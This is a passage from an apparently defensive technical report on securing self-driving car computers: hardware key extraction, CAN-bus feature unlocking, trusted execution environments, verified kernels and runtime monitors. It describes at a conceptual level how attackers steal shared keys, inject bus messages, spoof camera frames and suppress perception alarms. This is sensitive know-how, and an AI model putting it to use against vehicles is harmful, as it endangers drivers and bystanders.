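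The stolen attestation key may be the most serious result, because remote attestation relies on it. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News that the key lets an attacker pass off any machine as genuine secure hardware (*New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX*, 2025). AMD replies in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection and that it plans no countermeasures. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

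The equipment would not transfer directly to a vehicle. These interposers fit removable server memory, while Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 4 uses GDDR6, a faster type that is soldered to the board. None of the three attacks has been demonstrated on GDDR6 or on an automotive processor. An attacker would need a different interposer and more delicate soldering, although an owner or analyst has plenty of time for both.

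Driving computers could have the same weakness. If one encrypts its memory without checking that the data it reads back is the latest version, an attacker with access to the memory wiring might restore an old camera frame or an old set of weights. If it doesn't encrypt its memory, the attacker can read the data directly. A carmaker that relies on attestation also has to check whether the chip supplier's threat model includes physical attacks, because a server cannot distinguish a real car from a computer with that car's stolen key.

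### When the attacker is the owner

Many owners have a reason to attack their own car. A Tesla's configuration lists paid features such as faster acceleration, extra battery capacity and higher levels of Autopilot. Werling and colleagues argue that locking installed hardware behind a payment encourages people to break the lock.

Some owners can bypass a car's restrictions without breaking a chip. Electrek describes devices costing about €500 that plug into a Tesla's CAN bus and activate Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most advanced driver assistance, in countries that have not approved it. According to Carscoops, the device can make the car act as if it were somewhere that allows the feature. Teslarati reports that more than 100,000 owners in China had installed such modifications. At €500 each, that would be a market of €50 million, which could fund a lot of research into defeating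 future protections.

In spring 2026, Tesla detected the devices remotely and disabled the feature, without refunds, in cars in Europe, China, South Korea and Turkey. Tesla cited safety in its message to owners and said that some functions might return after a software update. Teslarati reports that some owners said they had been permanently banned even though they had bought the feature legitimately. In August, *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), a blog post by the accessory seller Basenor, relayed social media reports that Tesla was restoring access for some of them.

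Other carmakers rely more on authentication. According to optskug, Ford and GM have introduced secured networks that, like Toyota's, keep openpilot from working on affected models. Authentication is harder to bypass than a location check, but it also blocks owners who prefer other software.

An owner's changes can endanger other people, so a carmaker cannot dismiss them as the owner's risk. A device that can send messages on the CAN bus may become part of the TCB for the car's motion, along with whoever wrote its software. But strong protection can also keep out people with good reasons to look inside. The Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the announcement of the 2023 Autopilot talk, complains that Tesla's security stops third parties from reaching important user data. Camera recordings from the car could help explain a crash.

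### Does breaking one car open others?

| Case | What the attacker obtains | Use against other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla infotainment | Credentials tied to one car | None directly |
| Tesla Autopilot | A board's own key and the key to the model weights | The weights could help to design patches |
| Toyota steering unit | Message keys and an update key | The update key exposes other cars' message keys |
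| Renesas RH850 | Firmware | Depends on the secrets and flaws in it |
| Immobilisers | The method for deriving keys | Lets attackers work out other cars' keys |

In 2020, Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues used voltage faults to read the firmware of an immobiliser, the unit that stops a car from starting without its key. They recovered the schemes that Toyota, Kia and Hyundai used to derive each car's cryptographic key. According to Breier and Hou, an attacker could calculate some of these keys from public data in the key fob, while others had only three unknown bytes. Three bytes have about 16.8 million possible values, which a computer can search quickly. Using a different key in each car gives little protection if an attacker can work out all of them from one design.

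A rough calculation shows the value of keys that really are independent. Let F be the hours of initial research, e the hours needed to extract a key from each car, and N the number of cars. With separate keys, the total is

F + N × e

If all the cars share one key, the attacker's total effort is only F + e, plus the effort of using the key. Hogan and Melching's analysis (F) took at least 250 hours, and optskug links to a demonstration of the extraction (e) that lasts 18 minutes (0.3 hours). For 10,000 cars with separate keys, an attacker would need 250 + 3,000 = 3,250 hours and a visit to every car, compared with about 250 hours and one car if the message key were shared. If the update key had also been different in each car, e would have been much higher, because the attacker would have had to open every steering unit.

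Using a separate key for each vehicle makes repairs harder. According to Toyota's *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020), certain replacement units need the vehicle's security key before they can communicate. If a carmaker keeps all these keys on one server, an intruder who gets into it could steal them all at once.

A safer option is to remove the secret from the car. In an example by Breier and Hou, every gateway of one type contains the same password-like secret for workshop access. They replace it with certificates, so the gateway stores only a public key, which is useless to a thief. An attacker could still use a fault to skip the certificate check, but would have to do so on each car.

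The weights of a perception model are harder to make unique to each car, since cars with the same software version normally run the same network. Someone who extracts the weights from one car can design adversarial patches at home and use the patches against other cars. This makes the adaptive attackers considered in PercepGuard more realistic, though it would not invalidate its results against them.

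The chance q that an attacker breaks the TCB therefore depends on who the attacker is. It is close to 1 for a skilled owner with an Autopilot computer on the bench. If the attacker is a stranger who never touches the car, q may depend on whether someone has extracted a shared secret from another car.

### Could the attacker just cut a brake line?

Someone with hours alone with a car could cut a brake line, so protecting its chips from that person may seem pointless. Breier and Hou define when this kind of argument works. Let C(P) be the set of harms that an attack P can cause, and let v(P) list the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs. A simpler attack P′ makes P irrelevant if

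C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) in every component

The simpler attack has to cause all the same harms, be no harder in any respect, and be one that the designer cannot block. For example, Cybersecurity Help's *CAN Bus Injection in Tesla Model 3* (2025) describes a flaw that let someone with physical access inject messages into the car's network. While the flaw was open, an attacker had little reason to target a chip for the same purpose. Once a patch closes it, the chip may become the easiest route.

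The brake-line argument applies fairly well to a saboteur who wants one particular car to crash soon. Even then, the driver may notice a soft pedal or a warning light, whereas altered firmware could behave normally until the car reaches a certain speed.

The argument is weaker when a car is sold or rented. A mechanic checking a used car should spot a cut brake line but probably not altered steering firmware. The seller might also keep a copy of the car's credentials, which would remain useful until the manufacturer replaced them. In a rental car, an attacker could extract earlier customers' contacts and locations, which they couldn't get by damaging the brakes.

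Shared secrets pose the greatest risk to robotaxi fleets because they contain many similar vehicles. A passenger has only minutes inside, which is too short for most of these attacks, but maintenance staff have longer, and an analyst could study a computer from a scrapped vehicle. A stolen key that works across the fleet, or a flaw found in the extracted firmware, could affect every vehicle, possibly from a distance, whereas cutting a brake line disables only one.

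Risk assessments can easily miss this difference. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard that many carmakers follow, gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. Breier and Hou found that two of them rate every attack that needs physical access as "very low", even one that reads a fleet-wide key through an open debugging port.

The third method adds up points for difficulty. An electromagnetic fault on a start-up check scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker. Once the attack is published, it scores 11 (high feasibility) for an owner, because the work now takes up to a week instead of up to six months. Breier and Hou would therefore give a chip no credit for resisting such an attack until its supplier provides evidence. If a successful attack could cause major harm and either spread to other cars or defeat secure boot, they require tests on hardware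 that matches the production version.

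## Can protected execution environments cover perception as it runs?

Secure boot checks a driving computer's software at startup, but an intruder can take over the operating system later, while the car is moving. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects some code and data from that intruder. Moving PercepGuard into a TEE would protect its program and parameters, but it would still depend on the operating system for processor time and inputs unless the designers moved control of both into the TEE as well.

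### How TrustZone divides a processor

Arm designs the processor cores in most phones and many vehicle computers. Its TEE technology, TrustZone, gives a chip two "worlds". The normal world runs Linux or another large operating system, with its applications. The secure world runs a small operating system, often the open-source OP-TEE, and a few trusted programs. Yuhala, Ménétrey and colleagues (2023), in *Fortress*, describe how the hardware keeps the two apart:

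1. Each core works in one world at a time, and a bit in a protected register records which one.
2. When a program accesses memory, a hardware controller compares the address with a list of secure regions. It blocks the normal world from those regions, while the secure world can access everything.
3. To request a secure service, Linux executes a special instruction. This starts the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip, which saves the core's state and switches worlds.
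4. The trusted program does its work, and the monitor switches back.

TrustZone relies on secure boot because start-up code sets the list of secure regions before Linux starts. It also relies on the chipmaker to include the memory controller. The Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap computer popular for prototypes, has the secure and normal worlds but lacks the controller, so TrustZone cannot secure its memory.

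An intruder who controls Linux cannot read a trusted program's keys or change its code, so TrustZone provides secrecy and integrity. But the trusted program usually runs only when Linux requests it, and the intruder can delay or withhold the request. Yuhala and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model, as most TEE designs do.

### Why late results are dangerous in a car

Stopping a program often does less harm than stealing its secrets. In *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the computer scientist Ning Zhang gives the example of a credit card, which is better blocked than stolen. A car travelling at 80 miles per hour, or about 36 metres per second, is different because its driver needs access to the brakes.

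An intruder can also delay a protected program without stopping it. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) explains that many TEE designs leave scheduling and memory management to the untrusted operating system. The intruder could then slow the program by handling its memory requests late, or leave it waiting for a file.

If the planning software treats a missing message from PercepGuard as "no alarm", the intruder can suppress every alarm by not running PercepGuard. The intruder can cause false alarms in the same way if the software treats a missing message as an alarm. Encrypting or signing the messages would not help, because the intruder doesn't need to forge one.

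### RT-TEE: reserving time for trusted code

*RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) aims to guarantee that trusted code runs on time even if an attacker controls the main operating system. The hardware must provide control over which world can use each resource, a secure timer that can interrupt Linux, and a clock that nobody can change.

The timer lets RT-TEE divide the processor's time in advance. A top-level scheduler decides which world runs, and each world's own scheduler chooses among its tasks. Suppose the tracker and PercepGuard together need up to 6 milliseconds in every 33-millisecond frame. The designers reserve that time after calculating that every task can meet its deadline in the worst case. When the secure world's turn comes, the timer interrupts Linux. Linux's complex scheduler can stay outside the TCB because, if it is faulty, it can waste only Linux's share of the time.

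A task that runs on time may still have to wait for a sensor or a motor. RT-TEE therefore checks which device addresses and settings the normal world tries to use, and limits how long an untrusted task can occupy a shared connection. Complete device drivers would add a lot of code to the TCB, so RT-TEE records the messages a driver sends for a routine operation and replays them. This suits control software, which repeats the same few operations, but it is inflexible. According to the notes published with the code, Wang and colleagues' recordings work only on the hardware named in the paper.

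The team built versions for both the larger Arm processors that run Linux and the small ones in microcontrollers. It tested them on a simulated rover, a simulated plane, and a quadcopter in simulation and in real flight.

In a later demonstration, *Demo*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker who halves the processor's clock frequency while a drone is calculating its position. With ordinary OP-TEE, the calculation ran out of time, and at one point the drone was more than three metres off course, far enough to hit machinery. RT-TEE rejected the frequency change while critical tasks were running, so the error stayed small.

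The scheduling itself takes little time. A later system from the same group, AvaGPU, uses the same two-level approach, and its top-level scheduler needs less than a microsecond per decision. All the schedulers together, including the one in Linux, took up at most 0.82% of the tasks' running time. Reserving time probably adds more overhead, since the designers have to allow for the slowest case in every period.

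Protecting trusted code from interruption can also disturb software outside the protected environment. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) deals with this problem in small real-time operating systems, which rely on regular timer interrupts to keep time. If some of a car's driving software stays in the normal world, both that software and the trusted code need to run on time.

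### Ringmaster: using Linux without waiting for it

RT-TEE's trusted programs have few services available to them. A path planner may need files and a network connection, and adding those to the secure world would make the TCB much larger. Ringmaster, which Habeeb and Chen presented in January 2026 with two colleagues, lets a protected program, or enclave, use Linux for these services without depending on it for timing:

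1. The enclave writes a request, such as "read from this file", into a queue in memory that it shares with Linux.
2. It continues with other work.
3. Linux carries out the request and puts the result in a second queue.
4. The enclave checks the second queue the next time it runs. If there is no result, it carries on without one.

Ringmaster's small operating system handles everything that affects timing or safety. It manages the enclaves' memory, runs the clock and the scheduler, and contains the drivers for critical devices, such as a CAN or serial connection. It runs Linux as a task with a limited time budget. Linux handles the file system and the network, which need a lot of code and which a carefully written program can do without for a while.

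The main test used a real quadcopter with a Raspberry Pi 4B. The Pi planned a path from lidar readings and goals sent by a ground station, then passed instructions to the autopilot over a serial cable. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux program, killing it after the mission had started made the drone fail an obstacle-avoidance test. When the planner ran under Ringmaster, the drone avoided the obstacle even after the researchers had crashed Linux. Ringmaster controlled both the lidar and the serial cable, so the planner could still receive lidar readings and send instructions to the autopilot.

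The team also measured how much slower an enclave's requests to Linux are than an ordinary program's:

| Operation | Ordinary Linux program | Ringmaster enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 14.3 microseconds | 16.8 microseconds |
| Read | 1.6 microseconds | 3.0 microseconds |
| Write | 1.8 microseconds | 2.7 microseconds |
| Check a file's status | 3.5 microseconds | 12.4 microseconds |
| Read a large file | 947 MiB/s | 937 MiB/s |
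| Write a large file | 826 MiB/s | 804 MiB/s |
| Transfer data over the network | 111 MiB/s | 111 MiB/s |

The times for single operations are averages, but a deadline depends on the slowest case. The slowest read took 585 microseconds under Ringmaster and 84 in ordinary Linux, both short compared with a 33-millisecond camera frame. The throughput would be enough for several uncompressed high-definition cameras that each produce 124 megabytes per second, although the test read files instead of camera data and gave the enclave its own processor core.

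Ringmaster's trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million in Linux. Habeeb and Chen tested the trusted code but assume that it is correct. They exclude physical attacks, and attacks in which Linux slows an enclave by competing for the processor's caches or memory bandwidth. An intruder might therefore delay an enclave on a shared chip, despite the reserved time.

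Habeeb and Chen suggest adding a camera and vision software to the drone to look for fires or stranded hikers. The software would run in Linux, outside the protected environment. An intruder who took it over could only propose new destinations, and the protected planner would still avoid obstacles. In a self-driving car that relies on cameras, however, the vision software finds the obstacles, so it needs protection too.

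### What would have to move inside?

To protect a camera-based detector completely, designers would have to secure every component that handles the image or acts on the result.

| Component | What an intruder could do if it stayed outside | Difficulty of moving it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera driver and its memory | Replace frames or hold them back | Moderate; part of the driver has to move |
| Image processor | Alter the picture before detection | High; it has its own settings, firmware and memory access |
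| GPU and its driver | Change, slow or stop detection | Very high |
| Model weights | Change what the detector recognises | Low, but they need a lot of secure memory |
| Tracker | Invent or distort tracks | Low |
| PercepGuard | Switch off the alarm | Low; it processes only a few numbers per object |
| Link to the brakes | Drop commands or send false ones | Moderate; the driver is small, but designers must close every other route |

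The difficulty ratings are estimates based on how much code and hardware each component involves.

Fortress shows how part of a camera driver could move into the secure world. When the computer starts, trusted firmware reserves the device's control registers and data buffers for the secure world. A small trusted part of the driver then reads the data, and the rest of the driver stays in Linux. Yuhala and colleagues intend this to protect privacy in homes with cameras and microphones, but their prototype handles only audio. A car's camera produces far more data and has to deliver each frame on time.

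Moving the weights into secure memory would stop Linux from overwriting them. It might not stop Rowhammer, so error correction and regular checks of the weights would still be useful.

### Why the graphics processor is the hardest part

*Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) gives several reasons why GPUs are hard to protect. The Nvidia driver used in the study has about 46,000 lines of code, more than Ringmaster's entire operating system. A GPU also has its own scheduler, which doesn't prioritise an urgent task like pedestrian detection over a less urgent one like drawing a map. Ordinary software can't pause a GPU task once it starts. TrustZone can assign a whole device to one world, but cars share a GPU between trusted and untrusted programs. If the whole GPU belonged to the secure world, an untrusted GPU program could reach secure memory.

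Researchers have built several GPU enclaves that protect secrecy and integrity. Graviton changes the GPU's command processor so that each enclave gets its own memory, while HIX changes the CPU's memory hardware. StrongBox uses the protection in existing Arm chips, so it needs no new hardware. None of the three guarantees that a GPU task finishes on time.

AvaGPU adds that guarantee in software:

1. It gives each GPU task the priority of the program that started it.
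2. A special compiler adds instructions that make every GPU task check regularly whether it should pause. AvaGPU checks a signature before running an untrusted task, so an intruder can't remove these instructions beforehand.
3. An intruder might still exploit a flaw in a running task to skip the pause. AvaGPU therefore checks whether the protected task is making progress. If it isn't, AvaGPU suspends the untrusted tasks and kills any that don't respond.
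4. The secure world checks changes to the GPU's memory tables and settings, and replays recorded driver operations, as RT-TEE does.

The progress checks involve a trade-off. Let e be the task's normal running time, g the longest gap between checks, n the number of checks, Δ the time each check takes, and d the deadline. The task can recover from an attack in time if

e + g + nΔ ≤ d

Suppose a detector needs 30 milliseconds and has a 45-millisecond deadline. With a single check at the end, an attack could waste 30 milliseconds before AvaGPU detected it, bringing the total to 60 milliseconds and missing the deadline. With a check every 10 milliseconds, the attack could waste only 10 milliseconds. The total would then be 40 milliseconds plus the time for three checks, which meets the deadline if the checks take no more than 5 milliseconds altogether.

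Wang and colleagues tested AvaGPU on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia board for robots and other machines. In the first attack, the intruder cut the GPU's frequency from 1.3 gigahertz to 115 megahertz. In the second, malicious GPU tasks did not pause when requested while Autoware, the open-source driving system, was detecting and tracking objects in three dimensions. The table shows average running times in milliseconds.

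| Task and attack | Deadline | No attack | Attack | Attack with AvaGPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector, lower frequency | 50 | 10.6 | 56.2 | 12.3 |
| Image classifier, lower frequency | 50 | 1.6 | 38.9 | 1.9 |
| Autoware, tasks that refuse to pause | 250 | 48.5 | 338.8 | 56.7 |

Without AvaGPU, the applications in the frequency test missed 85% of their deadlines, and Autoware lost track of the objects around the vehicle. The attack on Autoware added an average delay of 290 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels nearly nine metres. With AvaGPU, the tasks met their deadlines under both attacks.

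AvaGPU increased the running times of a set of standard GPU programs by about 16% on average. It added 7,301 lines to the TCB, most of them for a reduced GPU driver. With AvaGPU, tasks began to miss deadlines when they used more than 69% of the available time, so software that already keeps the computer busier than that would need a faster computer or a smaller network.

AvaGPU needs the source code of each GPU task, which a carmaker may not have for a detector it buys from a supplier. Engineers would also have to repeat safety certification and timing tests after the compiler changes the program.

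Current vehicle computers have many of the necessary parts. Nvidia's DRIVE computers start a hypervisor and a small secure operating system, and Nvidia sells the Orin chip for cars as well as for boards like the one in the AvaGPU tests. A hypervisor can also isolate perception from less trusted operating systems, provided the hypervisor itself is sound. But Habeeb and Chen found it hard to identify any real products that use TrustZone to guarantee timing, and they observe that TEEs in deployed machines seem to be used mostly for secure boot and cryptography. A carmaker that wanted a protected detector that meets its deadlines would have to build much of it.

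### How false frames can deceive a protected defence

Suppose a carmaker runs the detector, the tracker and PercepGuard in the secure world with guaranteed time, but leaves the camera driver in Linux. An intruder who controls Linux replaces the live frames with a recording of an empty road. The detector finds no pedestrian in the recording, so the tracker creates no track and PercepGuard has nothing to check. The car may then hit someone even though every protected program worked as designed.

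The intruder could also make the car brake by inserting frames of a real pedestrian recorded on another journey. The label "person" would be correct and would match the pedestrian's track, so PercepGuard should raise an alarm only about as often as it does on ordinary footage. This makes a false frame inserted from inside the computer much harder for it to detect than an adversarial patch.

A genuine speed signal would make the second attack harder because the recording would have to match the car's current speed. The intruder could look for a recording that matches or alter one. If the tracker also ran outside the protected environment, the intruder would not need video and could send PercepGuard invented bounding boxes that fit the speed.

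In the Autoware test of AvaGPU, detection and tracking ran in the secure world, while the software that simulated the sensors ran in the normal world. That is reasonable for a test of timing, but in a car with the same layout, an intruder in the normal world could feed the detector a false scene without delaying its results. Habeeb and Chen warn that an enclave should not blindly trust data from devices that Linux controls.

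If cameras signed their frames, the camera driver software could stay outside the protected area, provided that trusted code checked each frame's signature and age. The check has to happen before the image processor changes the pixels, because the signature would no longer match afterwards. The image processor would therefore have to be inside the protected area or inside the camera. An intruder could still withhold frames, so the car would need a safe response to losing the camera feed.

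### Can a cryptographic proof replace the protection?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a receiver verify that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to hazard warnings between cars. A car that detects a cyclist behind a building could broadcast the cyclist's position with a proof that its detection meets published safety rules. Other cars could check the proof without access to the images or the model.

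Proving that a whole neural network ran correctly takes too long for driving. Hasan and colleagues cite an earlier method that needs 20 to 30 seconds for VGG16, an image-recognition network. At 30 frames per second, the car would receive at least 600 new frames in that time. Hermes' Seal proves only that the network's outputs meet certain conditions. In one of two case studies, it took 8 milliseconds to create a proof on a GPU and 1 millisecond to check it.

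One possible condition is that a car may start braking only if the probability of a relevant object is above 75%. The label is public and the exact probability stays secret. A valid proof shows that the car used a number above 75%, but not that the number came from the approved network or from a real image. Some passages in the paper describe the proof as evidence that the model ran correctly, which is a stronger claim than the one in the paper's section on scope. Hasan and colleagues assume that the secret inputs match the sensor's digital readings and exclude attacks on the sensors.

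An intruder in the driving computer could therefore enter a 90% probability for a cyclist who doesn't exist and obtain a valid proof. If the intruder could also use the car's signing key, other cars would accept the warning. The proof would need support from signed camera frames and a protected detector, which PercepGuard also needs.

### Three places to put the protection

Designers who can't protect everything have to decide which part matters most.

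| What runs in the TEE | Main costs | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from camera driver to brake link | A large TCB, slower GPU tasks, spare capacity and a lot of engineering | Flaws in the trusted code, physical attacks on the chip, and patches or projections that the defence misses |
| Only the perception defence | A small program and some reserved time | False frames, boxes or speeds, and an intruder who ignores the alarm |
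| Only a final check on commands | A small program, reserved time and control of the brake link | Wrong commands that look reasonable, and missing commands |

Only the first option protects perception itself from an intruder who controls the operating system, and none of the systems described here achieves it. Fortress covers an audio device, AvaGPU covers the GPU, and Ringmaster covers a planner with its lidar and its link to the autopilot. A system that combined them would also need to cover the image processor and run all the parts on one shared schedule.

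Protecting only PercepGuard is much easier but achieves little against the same intruder, who can falsify its inputs or discard its alarm. It helps more against an intruder with less access. For example, someone who has taken over one program on the driving computer may be able to damage PercepGuard's memory but not the camera driver or the tracker. With that memory protected, PercepGuard would keep working on genuine data.

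A final check can limit the harm from any earlier fault, including a patch that fools an untampered detector. *CyFence* (2025) describes such a check for control systems. The check runs in TrustZone and uses control theory to set bounds on how the system should behave. In a test on an anti-lock braking system, it effectively limited what the attacker could do and added negligible delay, even for such a fast system.

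The check works only if every command must pass through it. If Linux can also send messages to the brake unit, an intruder there can bypass the TEE. One solution would be to let only the secure world use the key that authenticates brake commands, so that the brake unit rejects anything the check has not approved. This would also stop an intruder in Linux from using the hardware security module to authenticate false commands.

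A check based on the car's own motion cannot determine whether the car should brake. Hard braking for a phantom pedestrian produces the same wheel speeds and forces as hard braking for a real one. If the detector misses a real pedestrian, there may be no command to check. To catch these errors, the trusted code would need its own evidence about the road, for instance from a radar it reads directly, and enough reserved time to apply the brakes itself.

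## Can the part that must be trusted be made small enough to verify?

A self-driving car's perception software is much too large to meet Anderson's size requirement, and moving it into a protected environment does not make it smaller. Researchers have instead tried to remove most of it from the trusted computing base (TCB). A verified kernel can isolate the critical programs from the rest, and a small monitor can check the driving software's output before the car acts on it.

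### How much code can people verify?

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. seL4, a microkernel, is one of the largest programs with such a proof. A microkernel contains only the functions that need full control of the processor, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), verifying seL4's roughly 10,000 lines took 25 to 30 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The table applies the same rate to other software discussed above.

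| Software | Lines of code | Person-years at seL4's rate |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 25 to 30 |
| Ringmaster's trusted operating system | 28,000 | 70 to 84 |
| Nvidia GPU driver in the AvaGPU study | 46,000 | 115 to 138 |
| Linux | Nearly 40 million | 100,000 to 120,000 |

These estimates are rough, because the effort may not grow in proportion to the code and better tools may have made proofs much less work since the seL4 team finished its main proof in 2009. They also do not include the driving software itself, which would add to them.

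Even if proofs were cheaper, perception would still have no specification to prove. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down exactly what the output should be for each input. A proof about a pedestrian detector would need a precise statement of which pixels show a pedestrian. Neural networks are also hard to analyse. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. A TCB that includes perception therefore can't meet Anderson's requirement.

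### How a verified kernel separates programs

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token that names one object, such as a block of memory, and lists what its holder may do with it. The kernel stores these tokens, so a program cannot forge one. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes what the proofs establish:

- The kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes.
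- A program can never gain more access than the system's policy gives it.
- A program cannot change data unless the policy allows it to.
- A program cannot read another program's data without permission.

On some processors, the proof extends to the machine code, so the kernel's TCB doesn't need to include the compiler. This addresses the compiler trap door that worried Anderson.

Suppose a carmaker runs Linux and the perception software in one partition and a small brake monitor in another, and gives only the monitor a capability for the brake connection. An intruder who takes over Linux can send the monitor messages but can't alter its memory or contact the brakes directly. The 40 million lines of Linux are therefore outside the TCB for the policy "only the monitor sends brake commands".

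The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite years of testing and use. But the proofs depend on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, and several of these are hard to meet in a car.

| Assumption | Possible problem in a car |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it works as modelled | Voltage faults and Rowhammer break this assumption |
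| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | People have reviewed this code, but the current proof does not cover it |
| No device writes directly to memory, or such devices behave properly | Cameras, GPUs and network hardware commonly write directly to memory |
| Secrets do not leak through timing | This matters less for motion than for secrecy |

Hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach helps protect against direct writes, provided that trusted software sets it up correctly. The proofs also cover only certain configurations. The seL4 project has found defects in configurations without a proof, including the one that runs a single kernel across several processor cores, and driving computers have many cores. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified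 kernel, and that building a system on a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified.

### The HACMS helicopter

The best-known test of this approach came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2013, a team of professional hackers broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. They could have crashed it or sent it wherever they chose.

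Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of its mission computer, which talks to the ground station and directs the separate flight computer:

1. They put the existing Linux software into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself but made the next step possible.
2. They split the software into several partitions with narrow connections between them.
3. They rewrote the most critical parts, such as communication and cryptography, to run without Linux.
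4. They left the camera software in a Linux partition and treated it as untrusted.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers then had six weeks to break in again and failed. DARPA next gave them access to the camera partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that they had all the code and documentation, and full administrator rights in that partition, but still could not break out of it.

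In February 2017, the team repeated the attack on the helicopter in flight with people on board, using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. It compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation. In August 2021, hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to break into the programme's smaller test vehicle, a quadcopter, as Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list.

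This is better evidence than an ordinary failed break-in, which Anderson considered inconclusive. The attackers started inside the system, and a proof explains why they stayed in their partition. But the result doesn't carry over easily to a self-driving car because, as DARPA notes, the camera was not critical to the helicopter. An intruder in the camera's partition could send false data to the mission software, which checked that data before using it. In a car that drives by camera, the false data might be "the road is clear", and checking that is the problem perception defences try to solve. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes a related point about the autopilot developed in HACMS, which guaranteed protection only against malformed messages, not against correctly formed messages with false contents.

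DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but gives no attack results for the trucks. Cost is one obstacle to wider use. The HACMS researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. *The seL4 Microkernel* (2024), which discusses ground vehicles, cautions that real products need many functions that seL4 leaves to programs outside the kernel, and that proofs for those programs can be prohibitively expensive.

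### Overriding a complex controller with a simple one

Separation protects a critical program from the rest of the software, but that program must still be simple enough to verify. The Simplex architecture provides such a program for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, which has a highly optimised main controller. A second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understood.

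The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, this means that the remaining distance d must satisfy

d ≥ vL + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, L the delay before braking starts, and a the deceleration. At 20 metres per second with a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and no delay, the car needs almost 27 metres.

This formula is easy to verify, but d comes from perception. If the detector misses the obstacle, the safe controller will not brake for it. In a standard Simplex design, the software that turns sensor data into distances therefore stays in the TCB.

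Jackson and colleagues argue that giving the monitor its own simple perception forces a choice. They doubt that a conventional monitor can be verifiable, avoid needless interventions, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions all at once. In snow, for example, a lidar reports many nearby reflections. If the monitor stops the car for only a few of them, the car will stop on an empty road, but if it waits for many, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can distinguish snow from a motorcycle would be harder to verify.

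### Certified Control: making the main system prove its case

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and Jackson and colleagues' solution relies on this. The untrusted main system does the difficult perception work, then gives the monitor a certificate containing a proposed action and sensor evidence that the action is safe. The monitor allows the action only if the evidence passes its checks.

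Their main example is a certificate for continuing straight ahead. A lidar point shows that light travelled from the sensor to that point without hitting anything on the way. Enough points spread across the lane can therefore show that there is no large obstacle nearby. The process works as follows:

1. The main system identifies points that look like snow and leaves them out.
2. It arranges the remaining points in rows that cover a rectangle the width of the lane.
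3. The monitor checks that every point is at least one stopping distance away.
4. It checks that the rows reach both sides of the lane, and that they extend from the top of the rectangle to the bottom.
5. It checks that the gaps between neighbouring points, and between rows, are small enough.

The main system can choose which points to submit but cannot hide an obstacle by leaving its points out, because that would leave a gap. To see why, let x₀ to xₙ₋₁ be the horizontal positions of the points in a row and δ the largest gap allowed. The monitor requires

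|x₀ − left| ≤ δ, |xₙ₋₁ − right| ≤ δ, and |xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁| ≤ δ for each neighbouring pair

Any object in the lane wider than δ must then cover at least one point. The lidar beam for that point would have hit the object, so the point would be too close and the monitor would reject the certificate.

Suppose the lane is 3.6 metres wide and the rectangle 1.5 metres high. If the monitor allows gaps of 20 centimetres within a row and 25 centimetres between rows, a certificate needs about 19 points in each of seven rows, or 133 points. If points may also lie up to 5 centimetres above or below their row, the certificate rules out any obstacle more than 20 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres tall, but it doesn't rule out a thin pole of any height.

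### What the Certified Control tests showed

The team tested the lidar monitor on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates for a clear path despite the confetti. The team then altered the main system so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The tests show that the idea works, but the paper gives no error rates or results from a full-sized car.

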